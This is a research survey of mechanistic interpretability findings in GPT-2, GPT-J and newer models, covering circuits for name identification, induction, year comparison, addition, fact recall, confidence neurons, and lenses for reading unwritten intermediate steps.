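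Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later "backup" heads always counteract the name movers to some degree, rather than switching on when they fail. They moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their values on one prompt towards their values on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, instead of deleting them. A head that switched on only after a failure would show no change at first and then a jump. In seven of the ten later heads that the change could reach, the contribution to the right answer instead rose roughly in proportion as the name movers' signal weakened. An eighth did the same once they also controlled 10.7. On this reading, ablation removes the signal that the later heads were already counteracting. Ten heads on one task is a small sample, and the intermediate steps are stronger evidence that the response is smooth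 than that it is linear. Wang and colleagues' experiment is still evidence that the later heads compensate when the name movers are removed, but the model may have no separate backup mechanism.

### Heads that push against the right answer

The other surprise was a pair of heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Removing them raises the circuit's score on this task from 3.10 to 4.07. Training normally removes what makes predictions worse, so the heads presumably help elsewhere. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads make the model less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

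McDougall and colleagues explained 10.7 by studying it on ordinary web text, from an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They named its main function copy suppression and described it in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, because it has just appeared and words often recur.
2. Head 10.7 picks up this prediction in the residual stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
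3. It lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On the name task, the name movers' prediction of "Mary" is also a copy of an earlier word. The head suppresses it in the same way, even though this time the copy is correct.

Several measurements support this account. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of cases in which removing head 10.7 affected the model's predictions most, and 80% of the sample showed all three steps. They also tested the weights directly, across the whole vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.72% of tokens, when the stream predicts the token, the head gives that token its highest attention score. Replacing the prediction with the token's ordinary input vector gave a much weaker match, which suggests that the second result doesn't come just from the head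 matching similar vectors. That was a possible explanation because GPT-2 uses the same table to read tokens in and to score them at the output.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they removed everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and within that output they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They then compared the damage with that of removing the head's whole direct effect on the output:

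share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression kept / change with the head's direct effect removed)

Averaged over web text, the account explains 76.9% of head 10.7's direct effect. Most of the head's effect on the model's accuracy is direct, so the account covers most of what the head does. It does not predict when the head will act or how strongly.

Copy suppression also helps explain why the model still performs well when the name movers are ablated. Without them, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads lower "Mary" by less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution rose after the ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase. The backup heads therefore explain only part of the model's recovery.

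The hedging idea also has some support. Removing head 10.7's direct effect moves the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether the head formed for this reason or whether the change in confidence is a side effect of suppressing copies. They also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so copy suppression doesn't require dropout.

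Wang and colleagues had named the head after its behaviour in one kind of sentence, but it does something more general across a wider range of text. The same may be true of much of the circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium and concluded that part of it is a general routine for copying one item from a list of options. The components are real, but the circuit's name, "indirect object identification", describes the researchers' task better than what the heads do.

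### Is the circuit a hidden process?

Wang and colleagues found the circuit in the released weights of GPT-2 small, without training the model further. Those weights are public, so anyone can repeat the measurements.

There is strong evidence that the model uses this circuit, at least its main route. Reversing the S-inhibition heads' signal reverses the answer. The circuit also correctly predicted that repeating both names would cause errors, since the model relies on spotting the repeated one. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another "John" instead of the extra "Mary" brought the rate down to 0.4%, so the longer text did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such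 sentences without knowing the circuit.

OpenAI's release documents contain no account of which components GPT-2 small uses to predict the name. The closest they come is Radford and colleagues' remark about "who" questions, which is about GPT-2's output, not the components that produce it.

Other methods find many of the same parts, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of path patching. The automated search by Conmy and colleagues returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, and its results broadly matched the head-level account. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for the directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. In GPT-2 small, removing a few of these directions at the second occurrence of the repeated name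 brought the model's choice between the names close to chance.

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-2 small's heads without using the name task, putting together heads whose activity rises and falls together on ordinary text. Between 81% and 85% of the circuit's heads fell into the main group for their class, compared with 70% in a copy of the network with random weights. The overlap is modest and shows only correlation, but the architecture alone can't explain it, because the random copy has the same architecture and a lower overlap.

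The case is weaker for the backup heads. Wang and colleagues' evidence for their role comes from a damaged model, and Ahmad and colleagues have described the effects of that damage differently.

### What the circuit leaves out

In the circuit that scored 87%, every feed-forward block still runs normally. Wang and colleagues removed only attention heads, because heads are the parts that move information between positions. Removing the first feed-forward block makes the model score the wrong name higher. Removing any one of the other eleven does little harm, but removing all eleven lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit shows where information about the names travels, but not much about how the feed-forward blocks transform it. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

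The object in the sentence affects how often GPT-2 small produces the right name, although the circuit doesn't account for it. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran 300 similar prompts and counted a success only if the first word the model produced was the right name. It succeeded on 79.7% of them. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 with the other seven objects. Any other first word counted as a failure, even "the", so many of these failures may not involve the wrong name. Logit difference compares only the two names, so it would miss those cases.

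The object also affects the choice between the names. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined the roughly 0.9% of sentences in which GPT-2 small scores the wrong name higher. The 26-head circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the other errors, the circuit chose the correct name, so it cannot explain the model's mistake. Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the mistakes when added to the circuit. On new sentences, their additions raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same structure never raised agreement on errors above 41%.

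The expanded circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original circuit had missed. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads were reading from the object with the information for "snack", which corrected 107 of the 137 mistakes. Much of the object's influence passes through the S-inhibition heads. The object can change how these heads treat the repeated name, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of the object is responsible.

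Sentences in which both names repeat are a harder case. The procedure that Wang and colleagues attributed to the circuit is to discard any repeated name and output what remains, which here would leave nothing. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the logit difference on such prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
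|---|---|---|---|
| only "John" repeats | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice, "John" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit scores far higher than its supposed procedure allows, and higher than the full model. Nainani and colleagues found that this is an artefact of the ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. That includes the connections that would carry the extra "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. Only the repeated "John" reaches those heads, so the S-inhibition heads always turn the name movers away from "John" and towards "Mary". The effect appears only on prompts that Wang and colleagues' templates did not include.

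In the full model, information about both repeated names reaches the S-inhibition heads. One of those heads, 8.6, attends about equally to each name, while the other three still attend more to the repeated "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit on these prompts, they found the same 26 heads. They needed to add only 10 connections to the original 110 for prompts with one extra "Mary", and 20 for prompts with two. The expanded circuits recover a little under 80% of the model's score. The model also does better when "Mary" is the first name in the text. They suspect this is due to head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name comes first. How the model chooses between the two repeated names is otherwise unexplained.

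## Which other computations were found in older models after release?

Since 2021, researchers have worked out much of how older models continue repeated text, compare years, add numbers and recall facts. They have also found neurons in GPT-2 small that adjust the confidence of its predictions, and reported attention heads that affect how it handles words like "not". The evidence is much stronger for some of these findings than for others. They came anywhere from under two years to about seven years after the model's release.

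| Computation | Model | Released | Described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated text | GPT-2 small | February 2019 | December 2021 in other models, by November 2022 in GPT-2 small |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 small | February 2019 | May 2023 |
| Adding with many narrow rules | GPT-J | June 2021 | October 2024 |
| Adding on a helix | GPT-J | June 2021 | February 2025 |
| Recalling facts: where it happens | GPT-2 XL | November 2019 | February 2022 |
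| Recalling facts: the steps | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | November 2019 and June 2021 | April 2023 |
| Routing in the last feed-forward block | GPT-2 small | February 2019 | 2026 |
| Adjusting confidence | GPT-2 small | February 2019 | June 2024 |
| Handling negation | GPT-2 small | February 2019 | 2026 |

### Induction heads

When a passage repeats itself, a language model can often continue the repetition, even if the phrase is one it never met in training. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic explained how two attention heads can do this together, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Suppose that a text mentions "Vera Lund" and later says "Vera" again, and that each name is one token:

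1. At "Lund", a head in an early layer attends to the token before it and adds a record to the residual stream that "Vera" came just before.
2. At the second "Vera", a head in a later layer gives a high attention score to any position with that record, so it attends to "Lund".
3. The later head copies "Lund" to the current position and raises its logit.

The later head is called the induction head. It uses a record written by a head in an earlier layer, so a model with only one attention layer cannot implement this mechanism. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer models without feed-forward blocks, which they had trained for the study because the weights were simple enough to analyse directly.

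In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed this up in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study of 34 models at many points during training. Induction heads formed in a short period early in training, when the models also abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the heads took away much of this ability. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes coincided.

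Both papers studied Anthropic's own models, so the evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads comes from Wang and colleagues, whose tests used repeated random tokens. Induction heads could explain how GPT-2 predicted the repeated word "plasma" in the 2020 logit lens experiments.

GPT-2's users could already see that it repeated phrases, but the two-step mechanism behind this was first described in 2021. Finding it in GPT-2 confirmed what research on smaller models had suggested.

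### Comparing years in GPT-2 small

Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small usually continues with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied 10,000 such sentences with 120 different nouns. They chose years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, here "17" and "32", so that the next token completes the end year. On average, the total probability of the later years was 81.7 percentage points higher than that of the other years.

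They traced this back from the logits with path patching. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the end of the sentence to "32" and copy it to the end. Two of these heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the name circuit. Induction heads make sense here because the prompt ends in "17", and the earlier "17" was followed by "32".

The feed-forward blocks in layers 8 to 11 then turn the start year into a preference for later years. Block 8 acts mainly through later blocks. Blocks 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and block 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them. No single neuron can separate earlier years from later ones for every start year, because its output vector is fixed and the cutoff has to move with the start year. Hanna and colleagues found that each of the most important neurons in block 10 raises some years and lowers others. Together,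 the top ten produce a rough cutoff in about the right place.

To test the circuit, the researchers changed the start year to "01" for most of the model and let only the circuit's connections carry the real year. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they did the reverse, giving "01" to the circuit and the real year to everything else, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning GPT-2 now favoured years that were too early.

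The circuit also explains some of GPT-2's mistakes. When a prompt gives 1732 as the year something ended and GPT-2 has to fill in the year it started, the answer should be an earlier year, but GPT-2 uses the same circuit and predicts a later one. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it uses different components and repeats "32". Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism is somewhere between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

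The circuit was a new finding, but earlier researchers had already found that language models' vectors for numbers lie roughly in numerical order. Hanna and colleagues saw the same order in the outputs of the relevant heads. When they deleted the start-year information that a linear method could find in those outputs, the score fell only to 64.7%, so it is still unclear whether GPT-2 relies on the ordering to make the comparison.

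### Addition on a helix in GPT-J

When GPT-J came out, Komatsuzaki reported that it could add, but not how. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5% right. They found that they could describe much of GPT-J's activation for a number a with nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

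The first value grows steadily with a. Each cosine and sine pair places the number a on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. The hand with T = 10 shows the last digit of a, and the hand with T = 2 shows whether a is odd or even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern by that name.

On a clock, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For example, each step on the clock with ten numbers is 36°, so to add 38 and 45, 38 is at 8 × 36° = 288° and 45 is at 5 × 36° = 180°. The total is 468°, which is one full turn plus 108°. That is three steps of 36°, so the last digit of the answer is 3.

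On the clock with 100 numbers, each step is 3.6°. The angles for 38 and 45 are 136.8° and 162°, which add up to 298.8°, or 83. An exact reading of this angle would be enough, but neighbouring numbers are so close together that a small error would give 81 or 86. Suppose the angle only narrows the answer to between 79 and 87. The last digit is 3, so the answer must be 83.

In GPT-J, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the calculation has four steps:

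1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The feed-forward blocks in layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the logit of the answer.

In their main causal test, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then patched in an activation for the original number. The real activation raised the original answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. A reconstruction from the fitted helix alone raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a fit made from powers of the first number by 3.09. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, the patch had no meaningful effect, so the method doesn't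 produce this result from just any pattern.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. These answers had the last digit right and the rough size slightly wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J was failing to carry a ten, but sums that needed a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low. They think the errors arise in the last step, where the final logits are also high for numbers 10 away from the answer.

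They could not isolate how the middle layers combine the two helices. Trigonometry offers one way:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

GPT-J might compute something like this, but other formulas could produce the same helix.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues had already found clock-like addition in a one-layer transformer that they trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported repeating number patterns in a GPT-2 model with extra training on arithmetic, and preliminary signs of them in larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark then showed that GPT-J, as released and without extra training, uses such a representation to add.

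### The rival account: many narrow rules

Four months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers and raise the logits of answers that fit. For "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a last digit, a remainder or two equal numbers. Each neuron raises the right answer's logit only slightly, but the right answer fits more of the patterns than any other number does.

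Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3 8B. They took the 3,200 neurons that mattered most for each type of calculation and compared the inputs that activated each neuron most with the inputs that a rule would pick out. They counted a neuron as following the rule if at least 60% matched, and 91% of the neurons followed at least one rule. They then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums.

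They repeated the main experiments on GPT-J and got similar results. However, they used numbers up to 300 and gave the model no instructions, and GPT-J got only 23% of the additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and told the model to output only a number. Both teams ran their causal tests on sums the model got right, so the two accounts of GPT-J are based on rather different sets of problems.

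The accounts overlap. A rule for "the answer ends in 3" and a rule for "the answer is in the eighties" would together pick out 83, just as the two clock hands do. A neuron that responds to every tenth number fits either description. The accounts differ on whether these neurons jointly build one representation of the sum, which later layers use, or whether each neuron separately makes certain answers more likely.

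*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in one feed-forward block. They fall into separate groups for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group computes where the sum falls in a cycle of that length. Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the block cut it only to 86%. The model uses the same neurons to work out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

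The two teams were therefore probably describing the same kind of neuron at different levels, at least in Llama. This remains uncertain for GPT-J, whose feed-forward blocks have a simpler design. Kantamneni and Tegmark found weaker evidence for the sum helix in Llama 3.1 than in GPT-J, and suspected that Llama also uses other methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes the related point that one model may use both rules of thumb and exact calculation.

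### Recalling facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where the model retrieves such facts, using a form of activation patching they called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", then restored one clean activation at a time.

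Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, could recover 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect. Meng and colleagues called this "unsurprising", since the model is about to produce its answer there, but described the effect at the subject's last token as "a new discovery". They proposed that the middle feed-forward blocks retrieve what the model has stored about the subject, and that attention later copies this to the end of the prompt. This supported Geva and colleagues' 2021 suggestion that feed-forward blocks work like a memory with keys and stored values.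 These findings don't establish whether locating a fact this way helps anyone edit it.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then asked how the fact gets from the subject to the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly, and described three steps. For "Beats Music is owned by", these are:

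1. At the last token of "Beats Music", early feed-forward blocks add many things associated with the company to the residual stream.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the end of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the end of the prompt read from the subject's last token and pick out "Apple".

For the first step, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the top words in one of GPT-2 XL's later layers included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and measured what share of the model's top 50 tokens were among them. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's starting vectors.

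Researchers tested the flow of information by stopping the last position from attending to the subject across a few neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

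Geva and colleagues unexpectedly found that the attention heads in the third step often encode links between subjects and their attributes in their own weights, so the heads do more than copy what the feed-forward blocks have retrieved. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, so the three steps may not explain the rest.

In February 2024, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda argued in *Summing Up the Facts* that recall also involves several independent contributions. They worked mainly with a model from the Pythia family, using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, regardless of what the prompt asks about it. Other heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many country names, even when the spoken-of subject changes. Some heads do both, and feed-forward blocks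 also add to the scores.

Suppose, for illustration, that the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 1.5 to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" gains 3.5, "Rome" 2 and "Spain" 1.5, so the model gives the right answer although neither group of heads has combined the subject with the relation. This complicates the three-step account, in which the relation helps to select the right attribute, though a model can use both methods at once.

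### A readable scheme in GPT-2's last feed-forward block

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, assigned specific roles to 27 neurons in GPT-2 small's last feed-forward block and found that the other roughly 3,040 could not be interpreted individually. Seven of the 27 are active on most ordinary text, and each responds to a different sign that the text is predictable, such as a clause continuing or a concrete date or name. The other twenty tend to be active together when the text is less predictable. Five of these push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", ten mostly suppress wrong candidates, and five respond to boundaries between clauses or paragraphs.

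The block tends to raise the probability of the correct next token less when more "predictable" neurons are active. The average increase is 18.7 percentage points with none active and 1.4 points with four. With five active, the block lowers the probability by an average of 0.4 points, and with all seven by 2.0. But even with all seven active, it moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, so on predictable text the block makes GPT-2 slightly less confident on average but more often right.

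Balogh wrote the scheme out as a short program, but by Balogh's own description it is a diagnosis of what the block is doing, not its cause. It describes which neurons are active together without showing that they control the block. Neuron 2123 reliably signals when the block is treating a token as an exception, yet setting it to zero changes GPT-2's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by less than 0.1%. Removing all twenty neurons in the exception group raises perplexity by 2.1%. A copy of GPT-2 with random weights shows no such grouping, so training produced the pattern.

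The study also found little sign that this block stores facts. Balogh added up the contributions of the unnamed neurons on 160 prompts, and the right answer ranked in the top ten for only 18. Most of those 18 prompts almost force the answer, such as "300,000 km per", which leads to "second". Balogh then applied a method that Dai and colleagues had used in 2022 to find "knowledge neurons" in BERT, which appeared to store particular facts. In GPT-2's last block, the method picked out many of the same neurons for nearly every fact. Removing the top twenty neurons for each fact raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 points, when it should have fallen if those neurons stored the fact.

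Balogh concludes that these neurons direct information rather than hold it, and extends the argument to Meng and colleagues' work. The evidence does not support that extension, because Balogh studied the last layer of GPT-2 small, using Wikipedia text alone, while Meng and colleagues found their effect in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The model may already have retrieved the fact by the last layer.

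### Neurons that adjust confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, June 2024) explains how some neurons can make a model less confident without favouring any particular word. These "entropy neurons" have unusually large output vectors, but the vectors point in directions that the model's output matrix shrinks almost to zero, so they have very little direct effect on the logits. The paper covers GPT-2 small and several other models.

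They act through the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Write h for the stream without the neuron, n for what the neuron adds, and U for the output matrix. If n is at right angles to h and nU is close to zero, then, leaving out constants:

logits ≈ hU / √(|h|² + |n|²)

If h has length 3 and n has length 4, the combined vector has length 5, so every logit shrinks to 3/5 of its previous value and the order of the words stays the same. If the top word's logit was 2 ahead of the next one, it is now 1.2 ahead, and the odds in its favour fall from about 7 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

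To test this, Stolfo and colleagues changed the neurons' activations while holding the normalisation scale fixed, and most of the effect disappeared. Researchers could overlook these neurons partly because a common way of measuring a component's contribution to the logits treats the scale as constant, which makes them appear to have almost no effect.

Researchers comparing GPT-2 models from different training runs had already noticed neurons of this kind and seen that they affect confidence. Stolfo and colleagues explained the mechanism and described a previously unknown type, token frequency neurons, which move a prediction towards or away from each word's overall frequency in ordinary text. Moving towards those frequencies is a sensible default when a prediction is uncertain.

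### Negation heads

The evidence is much weaker for the heads that Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*. They made 12,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a word or phrase such as "not", "never" or "cannot", and compared the probability of the same target word after each version:

score = log P(target after the positive version) − log P(target after the negated version)

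They then patched activations from the positive sentences into the negated ones. The heads with the largest effects were in layers 4 to 6, especially 5.11 and 4.4. On sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", removing the top heads raised the score. Removing random heads had little effect.

The score is hard to interpret. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure to handle the negation, but a model that takes account of "not" should also get a positive score, because adding "not" to "Paris is the capital of" should lower the probability of "France". By their measure, GPT-2 small fails on all the sentences about capitals, which could just as well mean that it responds to the negation every time.

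The result also reversed on 360 pairs from a public test of negation, where removing the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads favour positive statements in the paper's own sentences but respond to words like "not" in more natural text. They did not test this explanation. It also conflicts with their claim that removing the heads weakens GPT-2's handling of negation in the paper's sentences, because removing a bias towards positive statements should help. The experiments show that these heads affect how GPT-2 small responds to some negated sentences, but not that they form a mechanism for negation.

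## Do older models work through steps that they never write out?

A language model can write out its steps before it answers, but it can also do some of them within a single pass, which is one run through all its layers to produce one token. Only the result then appears in the text. For example, a model that completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" may first have represented a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model may also represent a word several tokens before outputting it. Researchers have strong evidence of both in large recent models, but much weaker evidence in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

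### Later tokens in GPT-J

Because attention heads read from earlier positions, work that GPT-J does at one token can help it predict a token much further on. *Future Lens* (Pal et al., 2023) tested how much a single GPT-J activation reveals about the tokens beyond the next one. The most successful method patched one activation from a middle layer into a short, unrelated prompt, which the researchers had trained to make GPT-J continue with the tokens from the original text. At the best layer, this method's prediction for the token after next matched GPT-J's own just over 48% of the time.

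However, GPT-J may not have worked out that later token in advance. An activation that only encodes "New" as the next word will often be enough to produce "York" after it, because GPT-J has learned to predict "York" after "New". Like a probe, the experiment also cannot show that the model stored the information for later use.

Wu, Morris and Levine took up that second problem in 2024. They described two reasons why an activation might help with later tokens. The model might compute something that is useless for the next token but will be needed later, which they called pre-caching. Or what helps with the next token might also help with later ones, which they called breadcrumbs. For instance, recognising that a passage is about cooking helps predict both the next word and the words after it.

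To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues changed how models are trained. In ordinary training, a mistake on a later token also adjusts how the network processes earlier positions. They blocked those adjustments, so each position learned only to predict its own next token. A model that relies on pre-caching should do much worse after such training, and this happened on an artificial task designed to reward preparation. On ordinary text, a network with GPT-2 small's design did only slightly worse, which favours breadcrumbs, although the difference grew in larger models. Wu and colleagues trained these networks themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about the released GPT-2.

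### Rhymes and two-step facts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Stronger evidence came from a newer model. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The GPT-J experiment had no similar step in which changing the represented word also changed the text before it.

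They also studied the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped activate features for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined two-step recall with a simple association between the cities.

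Some older open models can answer a two-step question by using the result of one lookup as the input to another, without writing out the middle step. In 2024, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues used the logit lens to read the middle step inside Llama 2, and redirected the model's answers by changing that step. This goes further than the fact recall that researchers found in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where a single lookup gives the answer.

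Whether a model plans ahead seems to depend on its size. Hanna and Ameisen studied Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One test used sentences that should end in a word such as "accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun, so it already needs some representation of the noun. In the larger models, features for the noun caused the choice of "an". Even those models seldom planned far ahead when they wrote rhyming couplets. If the trend holds for other families, GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, probably plans ahead very little. GPT-J's six billion weights put it in the middle of the range, but it had much less training than a Qwen3 model of similar size, so these results don't show whether it plans ahead.

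### The Jacobian lens

Researchers must train a substitute network before they can build an attribution graph. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It takes fewer resources to look for unwritten steps this way. The logit lens works poorly if a middle layer uses different directions from the last layer, so the J-lens first measures how the two layers are related.

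Suppose that one adds a tiny amount to one coordinate of the residual stream at a middle layer. Every coordinate of the final-layer stream will shift a little, both at the same token position and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is a matrix called the Jacobian. For GPT-2 small it would have 768 rows and 768 columns. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for many pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of ordinary text and took the average:

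J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(middle stream at position t), for t′ ≥ t

They did this separately for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiplied it by that layer's J and then applied the output step:

J-lens = Norm(Jh) U

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, this becomes the logit lens.

The lens averages over prompts to find what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say. In a hypothetical example, a nudge along one direction raises the logit for "spider" by 1 in every prompt, while a nudge along another raises it by 3 in half the prompts and lowers it by 3 in the rest. The second direction has a larger effect in any one prompt, but its average effect is 0, so the lens treats only the first as a direction for "spider".

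Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, wrote this preference as a product. For a small nudge in any direction:

size of the averaged effect = a × p × c

Here a is the average size of the effect in single cases, p is the share that survives averaging over later positions, and c is the share that then survives averaging over contexts. A direction with a = 4, p = 0.5 and c = 0.5 would count as much as one with a = 1 whose effect is always the same. In four open models, the lens's leading directions had consistently stronger and more uniform effects than random ones. The lens also picked out slowly changing variables in a two-layer transformer that Ostrow and colleagues trained on an artificial task. Since it can evidently find strong, lasting and consistent directions in very simple networks, finding some in an old model would not show that the model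 reasons in steps.

The J-lens has an advantage over the tuned lens on questions with an unspoken step. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. He says that because the tuned lens is trained to predict the last layer, it also learns what usually follows from a concept, such as a country's capital. The Jacobian measures the effect of a very small change to the activation. Such a change does not set off that further processing, so the Jacobian stays closer to what the activation contains at that moment.

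### What J-space is

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than coordinates, so almost any activation could be written as a sum of enough of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues limit each sum to a few directions, usually no more than 25, and add them only in positive amounts. J-space is the set of activation vectors that these limited sums can produce. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer.

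The lens is seriously limited because it can only show single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and a reader has to notice that they belong together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any indication of which ones the model is using to find the others.

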